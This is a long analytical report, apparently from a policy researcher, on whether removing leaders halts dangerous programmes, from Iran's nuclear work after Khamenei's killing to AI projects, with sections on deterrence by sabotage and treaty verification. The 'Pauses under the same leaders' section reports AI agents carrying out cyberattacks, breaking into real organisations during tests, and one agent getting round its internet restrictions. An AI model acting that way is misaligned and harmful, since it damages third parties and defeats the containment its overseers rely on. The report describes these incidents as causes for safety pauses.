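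None of these reasons explains why Khamenei's death would end the programme. The killing may have had other purposes, such as disrupting Iran's command of the war, whose legality most international lawyers dispute. If so, it would be unfair to call it a failed attempt to halt the programme. But its effect on the programme still matters to any government thinking of removing a ruler to halt one.

### What is known about the successor

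Ali Khamenei was an awkward target for anyone who wanted to halt the programme, because he both sustained and limited it. He issued a fatwa, a ruling under Islamic law, banning nuclear weapons, and for years resisted pressure to build one. He also let Iran enrich uranium almost to weapons grade. Salem and Gharagozlou, in *Cornered and wounded, will Iran now go for a nuclear bomb?*, suggest that his death could allow hardliners to reconsider the ruling.

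Some of the pressure to drop the fatwa predates both wars. In 2024 the Revolutionary Guards commander in charge of protecting the nuclear sites warned that Iran might reverse its nuclear policy. The pressure grew after the June 2025 attacks, and in March 2026 a hardline commentator said on state television that Iran must take steps to produce or possess nuclear weapons. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, declared the fatwa dead.

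Mojtaba has said little. In his first address as leader, read out by a newsreader, he promised revenge but did not mention the nuclear programme. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in March he expected the policy to stay much the same but did not yet know the new leader's views. In October, Iran still maintained that its programme was peaceful.

On 24 July the New York Times reported that US agencies believed Mojtaba Khamenei was more interested in acquiring a nuclear weapon than his father had been, and that the killing had intensified Iran's nuclear ambitions. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, which summarises that report, officials said he favoured a thermonuclear warhead that would fit on a long-range missile. That would be far more ambitious than the crude device American officials had earlier thought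 Iran was considering.

This is an assessment that officials described to a newspaper, and there is no public record of Mojtaba ordering such a weapon. The same agencies saw no move to restart enrichment or weapons development. The assessment could suit an administration considering more strikes, but it is also embarrassing for that administration, which had just helped to kill Mojtaba's more cautious father, so it is hard to dismiss as propaganda.

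ANI's *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* reports that the assessment of his views relies on material from before the war, including intercepted communications, and not on anything gathered since he took power. This evidence therefore can't show that his father's death changed his mind. If the assessment is right, he already wanted a bomb more than his father did, and the killing put him in a position to order one. The Americans held some of the evidence before the strike, although it isn't clear whether anyone had concluded this from it or expected him to take over.

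Mojtaba's control of the government is also uncertain. The strike that killed his father injured him, and he has been in hiding and has had limited contact with other officials. Salem and Gharagozlou write that the Revolutionary Guards have been increasing their control of the country. Even if Mojtaba wanted to stop the programme, outsiders might not know whether he could make the Guards comply.

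### What inspectors can and can't check

According to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, the agency's inspectors cannot locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the inspectors had visited only one nuclear site in the previous three months, the power station at Bushehr.

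The percentages refer to the share of uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. It makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and about 90 per cent of the uranium in a typical weapon. Most of the enrichment work is done well before the uranium reaches 60 per cent. If enriched further, the 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

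Both figures are estimates for 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked, and nobody outside Iran has been able to update them. Most of the lower-enriched material, about 6,024 kilograms, was enriched to no more than 5 per cent, the range used in ordinary power stations. Another 184 kilograms was enriched to up to 20 per cent, from which Iran could reach weapons grade much faster. The IAEA aims to detect within a month any diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, but by mid-November it had been unable to check Iran's stock for seventeen months.

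Iran's enriched uranium may not have been moved. In February the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was intact, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. In July Grossi said he believed the stocks were still at Iran's nuclear facilities, according to *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But satellite pictures had shown regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance before the February attack. By 18 November Grossi said he couldn't tell where the material was or what had happened to it, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

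IAEA inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant they were due to visit on 13 June 2025. The agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

| | Just before the June 2025 attacks | 27 February 2026, the day before the war | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
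| Workshops that make centrifuges | Closed since February 2021 | Closed | Closed |
| The three main enrichment plants | Open | Closed | Closed |
| New Isfahan enrichment plant | First visit due on 13 June | Closed | Closed |
| Undamaged research reactors and laboratories | Open | Inspectors had visited each at least once | Closed |
| Bushehr power station | Open | Open | Open |

Iran has not reopened any sites to inspectors since the November report. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would get no access until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA couldn't demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

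Iran's fear of inspections is reasonable, though some of its objections sound like excuses. Gharibabadi said that inspecting the damaged sites would probably help the United States measure how well its weapons had worked. Washington has also offered a $20 million reward for information about the programme, and Iran says the money could tempt inspectors to spy. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control predicts this kind of refusal. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors from returning. Grossi has proposed that access resume in small steps without waiting for a wider political deal.

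The lack of inspections also makes it harder to reach a deal. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) argued after the first strikes that, without inspectors, negotiators would have to rely on their own countries' intelligence and would have no agreed facts to start from.

### Which effects came from the killing?

The inspectors lost track of the uranium in June 2025, when Ali Khamenei was still alive, so his death can't be the cause. The gap in what they know about centrifuges dates from February 2021, when Iran closed the workshops to them.

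The 2026 war ended IAEA inspectors' visits to nine undamaged facilities, mostly research reactors and laboratories. Iran had carried out plutonium experiments at one of those laboratories in the 1990s, and the IAEA can no longer confirm that no such work is going on there. The killing and the bombing happened together, but Iran's stated reasons for refusing access concern the attacks and the threat of more, so it would probably have kept inspectors out of the same sites if Khamenei had survived the war.

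The apparent pause in nuclear work also began before Khamenei died. In October 2025 Grossi said that inspectors saw no sign of substantive work at the bombed sites, according to Iran International. On 27 October 2026 he told the Security Council that the IAEA had identified no repair or reconstruction at any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress in written testimony that the 2025 strikes had obliterated the enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it.

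Outsiders therefore saw no rebuilding in the eight months before the killing or the eight months after it. The damage, or Iran's fear that anything it rebuilt would be bombed, could explain this without any change in policy. Nothing visible at those sites suggests that the new leader stopped work that his father would have continued.

Grossi stressed, however, that the lack of evidence of rebuilding is no substitute for physical access, according to Fakti.bg's *IAEA*. His statement also covers only damaged facilities, and a government that expects more air strikes has good reason to build somewhere else. American officials believe that Iran has moved centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, a heavily fortified underground complex near Natanz. Israeli intelligence puts the number in the thousands, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ANI cites. Iran has kept inspectors out of the complex,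 though its foreign ministry insists that the country has declared all its nuclear activities to the IAEA.

### Did the killing help?

Defenders of the attacks can point to a large loss of capacity. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that Iran once had about 20,000 centrifuges at its three main enrichment sites and now has few or none there. Grossi told France 24 after the first strikes that Iran still had the knowledge and material to make a few weapons but would need time to rebuild its industrial base. American agencies thought the setback might last only six months if Iran started repairs immediately. It didn't, so the delay at those sites has already lasted much longer.

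These are arguments for bombing enrichment plants, and most of the damage to those plants dates from June 2025. Killing Khamenei could also have helped to halt the programme if it made his successor, Mojtaba, more afraid to build a bomb. Mojtaba knows that his enemies can find and kill a supreme leader, and he might expect them to kill him if he ordered a weapon built.

The best evidence for this view is the June memorandum. The Jerusalem Post's analysis described Iran's willingness to give up or dilute its 60 per cent uranium as the central concession that made a deal possible. Mojtaba's government made that concession less than four months after his father's death. But the memorandum failed before anyone removed any uranium, and by 21 November Araghchi was calling the surrender of the stockpile a "red line", according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection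 Stonewall* (2026). The bombing and the damage to Iran's economy may also have contributed more to the concession than the killing did, since Ali Khamenei's negotiators were still talking two days before he died.

The Jewish Press, which supports the strikes, argues that Iran's best protection against attack is to let inspectors in. Secrecy has certainly prolonged suspicion. But before June 2025 inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost every day, and Israel attacked anyway, so an Iranian official could reasonably doubt that opening the sites would be enough to prevent an attack.

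Critics argue that the killing replaced a cautious ruler with a more determined one and strengthened the people around him who want a bomb. Sina Azodi, who has written a book on Iran and the bomb, told Salem and Gharagozlou that fear of American and Israeli attacks had been one reason for Iran's restraint. That reason was gone once the attacks came anyway. Perkovich described this conflict between coercion and removal.

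Azodi also doubts that a bomb would make Iran safe. Iran's missiles can't reach the United States, and he doesn't think even 50 warheads would deter a country with 5,000. He expects Saudi Arabia to seek its own bomb if Iran gets one, as its crown prince promised in 2018. Mojtaba may weigh these points differently, especially if he compares his father's fate with that of North Korea's rulers.

The critics' complaint that the uranium is unmonitored is a stronger objection to the 2025 strikes than to the killing, but unmonitored uranium is more dangerous if the new leader wants a weapon more than the old one did. On the public evidence, the critics have the better case about the killing. Its defenders can't yet point to any nuclear work that stopped because of it, and there is some weak evidence that it put a more dangerous man in charge. That judgement could change if inspectors regained access.

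### What evidence would settle the dispute

Inspectors would first need to find and measure the uranium. If the containers are still in the Isfahan tunnels and the amounts match the June 2025 estimates, Iran has not used its quickest route to a bomb. If some are missing, inspectors would need to establish when they were removed, because a removal in the autumn of 2025 would have happened under Ali Khamenei, while one after March 2026 would be evidence against his successor.

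Pickaxe Mountain needs the same scrutiny. Inspectors could count the centrifuges there, compare them with Iran's production records and take swabs for traces of uranium, which can reveal how far it has been enriched. Centrifuges still in crates would be consistent with a government that wants to be able to enrich uranium later. Running centrifuges would show that the programme had moved underground instead of stopping. In that case the critics would be right about the danger, though not necessarily about its cause.

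Orders and spending after March 2026 would be better evidence about the successor than remarks from before the war. An order to design a warhead, or a new religious ruling that allowed one, would support the American assessment of Mojtaba. If it emerged that he had turned down a proposal to do either because he feared another strike, defenders of the killing would have their first direct evidence that it deterred him.

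Records of the February talks would help show what Ali Khamenei would have done if he had lived, which even full access to Iran's sites would not reveal. If he had been ready to give up the 60 per cent uranium, the attackers killed a ruler who might have accepted much of what they wanted. If he had refused outright and his son agreed only because he feared the same fate, the June concession would count in favour of the killing, even though it didn't last.

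## Whether removing the controllers would halt an AI programme

Even a successor who sincerely wanted to halt an AI programme might be unable to find everything she had to shut down. Copies of a trained model can be in many places at once, unlike a kilogram of the Iranian enriched uranium that IAEA inspectors can't find. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI development is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because it happens inside commercial clouds (data centres that rent out computing power). Anyone who gets one copy of the model weights can also compress it, smuggle it out or train it further on public data.

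She would also give up more by stopping than if she were abandoning a bomb programme, because a country's businesses use its best AI models every day, whereas it hopes never to use a bomb.

### What a removal leaves behind

Removing a company's chief executive, or the minister in charge of a state project, doesn't delete the model's weights. The successor inherits them, and anyone who has already stolen a copy keeps it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers from stealing their models. He cites researchers at RAND, who think reliable protection is years away. The disorder after a removal would make theft easier, and a frightened engineer could simply copy a model, whereas the looters at Tuwaitha had to carry barrels away.

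Removing the controllers before training is finished would not necessarily stop it, because a successor could resume from the latest saved copy of the partly trained model. Developers regularly save such copies so that they can restart after a fault.

The staff can work elsewhere, and rivals would be glad to hire them. A violent removal might frighten some of them out of the field, which would slow the work. It might also persuade their government to move the rest to a guarded, secret laboratory, where outsiders would know less about their work.

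Removing the controllers would affect research knowledge least, because so many people share it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, notes that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. AI researchers publish papers and change employers, so their methods probably spread more easily than wartime bomb designs did.

Compute is the part of an AI programme that most resembles a nuclear programme, because nobody can copy a data centre or smuggle it away. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2 per cent of US GDP. But removing the person in charge leaves the machines running, because a training run doesn't need daily orders from a chief executive. If one AI company closes,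 the owner of an expensive data centre will look for another customer.

A removal might do more damage to the programme's funding. Investors who had backed a particular founder could refuse to pay for the next computing cluster if his deputy took over. But a government that considered the work vital could replace their money, and a foreign attack would give it a reason to.

### How soon others would catch up

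Even a complete halt at one company would cause only a short delay if others were close behind. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Its earlier report, *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), found lags of between 5 and 22 months, depending on the test. Epoch measured the gap differently each time, so the estimates don't show how fast it closed. Both rely on test scores, and a model that matches another on tests may be worse at long or unfamiliar tasks. But other closed models may be closer to the leader than the open ones are.

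The gap between the leading project and the next one roughly limits how much time a removal can gain. Suppose the removal permanently halts the leading project, and the next project, in a country the attacker can't reach, is three months behind. If the second project keeps up its pace, it will reach the feared capability three months later than the leader would have. The delay would be longer if the second project had been relying on the leader's discoveries, and shorter if it hired the leader's staff. To gain much more time, the attacker would have to stop the second project as well, and then the third.

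Unless an agreement with inspections were close, a government would be risking a war for the sake of a single financial quarter.

The delay would be longer if only one country had enough chips for the dangerous training run. Brundage expects other states to be close behind the United States, held back mainly by limited computing power for adapting and running AI systems. If he is right, outsiders who want a longer delay should focus more on who has the chips than on who runs the company.

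### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for stopping a rival's AI project by force is aimed at the project and its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four steps:

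1. A state sees a rival trying to be the only country with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. It expects to be in danger whether or not the project stays under control. If the rival controls the system, it can dominate everyone else, and if the rival loses control, the system itself is the threat.
3. The state therefore prepares to sabotage the project before it succeeds. It can begin with espionage and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally attack data centres physically.
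4. The rival expects this and doesn't make the attempt. Each side's ability to sabotage the other keeps both from racing ahead.

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would survive to strike back. Under MAD a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike before its rival has attacked anyone. In just war theory's terms, MAIM is a standing threat of preventive attack.

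Hendrycks and colleagues think that states are already in this position, because sabotaging a large AI project is fairly easy and protecting one is expensive. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and make their projects more open to one another.

None of the steps they list involves killing or deposing leaders. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes "frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers", though not of controllers, among the things China might do to slow American AI. He places these assassinations between secret sabotage of data centres and missile strikes on them, and thinks China is less likely to choose an option the more severe it is. He is predicting what a state might do, not recommending it. The word "frequent" matters because a single killing would leave thousands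 of other researchers at work.

### Whether the deterrence would hold

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tests the argument for MAIM by splitting it into three claims and giving each a probability. He assumes the United States is ahead and China does the sabotage, though he says the roles could be reversed.

The first claim is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence. Delaney gives this claim about a 70 per cent chance of being true. One reason for doubting it is that even a superintelligence might not be able to disarm a nuclear power, which can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks and would probably have dozens of warheads left to fire. Another is that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

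The second claim is that China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, which Delaney considers 60 per cent likely if the first claim is true. China would fear escalation, and it might hope to steal the weights and catch up instead. There is also no obvious moment to strike, because an American company could enlarge its data centres a little at a time. Delaney answers that an unclear threshold can still deter. Russia doesn't know which intrusion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. He also points out that a country short of chips may be unable to compete even if it steals the models.

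The third claim, also at 60 per cent, is that America backs down rather than risk a world war. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning an AI race, and China might agree to limit its own AI work in return. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, or expect to continue AI work in underground data centres or across many small sites. Delaney replies that AI computing is still highly concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage, and that defending it would take so much time and money that China might catch up.

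Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. That seems too low on his own definitions, since the second claim already includes a six-month delay. The chance of the delay is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that America also gives in. The difference matters because the American government could start again after a delay, but might agree to a halt if it gave in.

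Other critics are more doubtful. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat isn't credible, because an attacker might have to hit hundreds of targets and nobody has defined the point at which it should strike. It proposes instead that the great powers show restraint, reassure each other and make themselves harder to hurt.

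Supporters and opponents of MAIM also want opposite things from data centres. Delaney explains that someone who wants sabotage to work should prefer remote data centres without the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into a project and disrupt it without missiles. But a data centre that Chinese spies can get into may also be open to other thieves. Weak security could therefore help a state delay a project while making it much harder to stop the resulting model from spreading.

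RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something closer to the opposite approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries develop, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. They draw on the Cold War, when making a first strike less rewarding helped to stabilise the nuclear rivalry.

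Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would lower the incentive to attack, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous project. A data centre that can withstand a foreign strike may also be harder for anyone to shut down after an accident. People who worry mainly about war have good reason to prefer this strategy to MAIM, but those who worry mainly about losing control of AI may prefer a threat that could slow the work, even at some risk of war.

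### When leaders would be tempted to strike

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, concludes that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. After examining three scenarios, it also finds that states are more likely to attack to keep their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one. The more likely attacker would therefore be a country that already has AGI, and stopping a rival's project would not stop the attacker's own.

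Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four things that the study says matter most. Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and writes the newsletter. The four are:

1. how power is expected to shift between the two countries
2. how well a preventive attack would work
3. how much the attack would cost
4. whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the stronger rival makes excessive demands.

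Leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be fast and whoever builds it first will stay ahead. This is the commitment problem applied to AI. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, leaders have less reason to attack, because a country that is behind has time to catch up.

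By these standards, removing the controllers is a poor form of preventive attack. It does badly on the second standard because the weights, staff and chips survive. It may also have very serious consequences, depending on who the controllers are. A government could therefore have a strong motive for a preventive attack but little reason to choose this kind.

Leaders' beliefs about AGI may affect how carefully they decide. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran exercises in which participants advised the US government after an AGI had been developed. Those who thought that being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is weak evidence of what a president would do, because people in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice. But it's worrying, because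 the usual procedures are where officials would ask whether an attack would stop the work.

Others think governments will be too sceptical to attack. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them underestimate the danger of AI escaping control but also makes preventive war less likely. Brundage is more pessimistic. He argues that governments took a long time to develop nuclear deterrence, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks, and that leaders might strike on incomplete information if they thought a point of no return was near.

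### What CNAS proposed

The summary of *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that officials use an exercise to explore in what circumstances, and by what means, the United States might try to block a Chinese AGI project. Officials could well conclude from such an exercise that it should never do so. The recommendation is much milder than angry headlines that year suggested, which accused CNAS of wanting to bomb China's data centres.

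CNAS assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is near or already exists, and doesn't predict when it will come. It describes AGI as a rising priority in Beijing, but not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley. It also argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost. Both points weaken the case for attacking China's programme. CNAS recommends better tracking of what goes into AGI, and talks with China about it.

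The press concentrated on other passages. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Jacob Stokes, the report's lead author, describing missile and bomb attacks as the final option, which "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". The headline presents this warning as a recommendation. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports him saying at an online event that American agencies, including the Defense Department, should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese efforts. Both outlets quote options concerning AI systems and data centres, not China's leaders.

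*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls talk of such strikes indistinguishable from terrorism and points out that both countries have nuclear weapons. It overstates what the CNAS summary recommends, but its reaction suggests that even planning for an attack could make Chinese officials more suspicious.

CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. A government that did so would acquire the dangerous capability, as the Allies did when they recruited Germany's weapons scientists. Such preparations would make it harder for Chinese leaders to believe that an American demand for a halt was about safety.

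### What killing leaders would add

Killing an AI project's leaders would delay it less than destroying its data centres. Work could resume as soon as a deputy took charge, whereas replacing the chips needed to train a large model might take months or years.

Killing the leaders as well would help only if the survivors decided not to rebuild. That could happen if one ruler or founder had forced the project on colleagues who thought it reckless. But the attacker would need to know what those colleagues privately thought, and the bombing might convince them to support the project.

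Killing the controllers also removes people the attacker may need. MAIM is supposed to make a rival's leaders back down, and a negotiated slowdown requires someone who can accept the terms and make the engineers obey. If nobody knows who is in charge, the attacker has nobody to persuade. Outsiders already have this problem in Iran, where they can't tell how far the Revolutionary Guards would follow Mojtaba Khamenei.

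The risk of nuclear war depends partly on the target's authority. The head of an AI company does not command nuclear forces, but her government may be able to continue the work without her. The president of the United States or China does command nuclear forces, and could probably stop a national AI project. The people whose removal is most likely to affect the programme are therefore also the most dangerous to attack.

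Killing the leader of a nuclear power could look like the start of an attempt to destroy its arsenal. Nuclear states have prepared to retaliate even if their leaders are killed or cut off. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to get a launch order out even if its leaders were dead. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if a hostile attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. An attacker who killed a leader could therefore still face retaliation, and the killing itself might trigger it.

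A strike on data centres would be dangerous too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes it as hard to imagine that China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But a government that has lost a data centre still has its leaders and can still communicate with the other side, so it has a better chance of limiting the conflict.

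Nuclear weapons also weaken one motive for attacking, the fear of being dominated by a country with more advanced AI. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that even a country with a massive lead in AGI can't fully impose its will on an adversary that could still answer with a devastating nuclear strike. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly says that a decisive advantage would require reducing the expected damage from retaliation to a bearable level, which is technically very demanding. It adds that foreign governments might still be extremely concerned and be tempted into preventive conflict with the United States. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't address the fear of an accident, because the threat of retaliation can't deter an AI system that nobody controls.

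### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The clearest example of what can happen when someone removes the head of a leading AI company is OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

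By late Sunday, talks about Altman's return had failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. On Monday 20 November more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a mostly new board.

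OpenAI's board controlled the nonprofit that governed the company, and it had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive. But it did not control the people and resources he needed. The staff could leave together, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. They also had money at stake, because they had been hoping to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and legal rights to continue.

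A successor who wants restraint can't deliver it if the staff can take the work elsewhere. Shear's short tenure is therefore the most discouraging part of the story for anyone hoping a new leader will bring a halt. Two months before taking office, he had said publicly that AI development should slow down, to a 1 or 2 if its speed at the time was a 10, but he was in office for only about three days.

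Still, the board did not dismiss Altman in order to halt OpenAI's research. Shear said that the board had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also explained themselves badly and seem to have had no firm plan for who would take over. A better-prepared board might have kept its new chief executive in place.

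If a foreign government killed a chief executive, his staff could not get him reinstated, but they would still know how to continue the work, and a partner would still have the chips they needed. Their own government would also have much more reason to help them than any government had in November 2023.

### What courts and regulators have done since

No court or government is publicly known to have removed the head of a leading AI company since then. The closest case has been a dispute over control of OpenAI, which Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. Musk sued as a private individual with a competing AI company, so the case was not a government's attempt to stop dangerous work.

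The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more power, because they supervised OpenAI's nonprofit. In October 2025 they allowed the restructuring on conditions and left Altman in place. One condition concerned OpenAI's safety and security committee, which can require the company to hold back a model. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and Altman isn't on it.

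These officials changed who could block a release but left the company's leaders in place. Blocking a release doesn't halt the programme, since the company can keep training a model it hasn't released, and it depends on the committee being willing to act. But the staff have no dismissed leader to follow elsewhere, and Nexperia's experience shows how hard it is for a court to control a company's work in another country even after removing the company's head.

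### Pauses under the same leaders

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work while their leaders stayed in post. OpenAI found in July that its AI agents had probably carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training, the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

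Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured security tests. It then stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped a training run after an agent in it got round restrictions on its internet access. The company then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as testing and running them with tools, until it was confident it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. Altman was still chief executive, as Dario Amodei was at Anthropic.

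These pauses show that an AI company's leaders can stop important work within days if they want to, and that their staff will accept it. The pauses did not lead to a mass resignation like the one threatened in 2023. They are also a reason to be careful about removing such leaders, because an order to stop is most likely to work when it comes from someone the engineers already obey.

The pauses fell short of what a frightened foreign government would want. The August ones were temporary and partial, and OpenAI planned from the start to resume the work it stopped in September. Both companies acted after embarrassing incidents, not because a rival state had demanded it. Competition also limits how long such restraint can last. Brundage noted in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. Semafor reported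 that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still paused some work that summer, but most public information about how much it stopped comes from the company itself.

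## How a successor could prove that an AI programme has stopped

A foreign government that feared an AI programme enough to consider removing its controllers would want evidence, beyond a successor's word, that the work had stopped. It would need to know who now gives the orders, where the chips are, what they are running, who has copies of the model weights and where the key staff have gone. It would also need a way to respond if the work restarted.

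The most detailed plan for such checks is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of what governments could sign. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted the treaty, and they concede in a conference paper of the same title that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. They wrote it for a coalition led by the United States and China, but inspectors could use most of the same methods in a country whose leaders have just been overthrown.

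*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how well such methods would work against a state determined to cheat. It is a RAND working paper and had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

### What counts as stopping

The MIRI draft defines a halt by the amount of computation in a training run, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. Further training of an existing model may use at most 10²³ FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would have covered some models that companies were already training in 2025.

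The draft lets people keep running existing models. That suits a government that fears what the programme might build next, but much more is needed if the fear is of a model the programme has already built.

### Who gives the orders

A new government shows it is in charge mainly by getting people to obey it. It can ban the work by decree, and the draft would have it set up an agency to punish researchers who ignore the ban. But a decree doesn't show whether a general or a former minister still has his own laboratory. A better test is whether inspectors can enter sites belonging to every group that might resist, including the armed forces and the company's private partners. If the government promises access and soldiers turn the inspectors away, outsiders at least learn who controls that site.

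One provision of the draft would weaken this test. It gives foreign inspectors less physical access to military and intelligence data centres, and relies more on automatic monitoring, so that armies and intelligence agencies will accept the agreement. After a removal, supporters of the old leadership might well continue the work in those same data centres.

Baker and colleagues discuss the related problem of how to tell whether a company that breaks the rules has its government's support. They suggest requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations, which they should notice before foreign inspectors do. A government that reports a secret project probably isn't behind it, while one that stays silent comes under suspicion. The requirement would be hard on a successor in its first weeks, when it may not know what is happening in its own data centres.

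### Where the chips are

The draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. It covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of these, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own one. Inspectors and the government would build up a register of chips in four steps:

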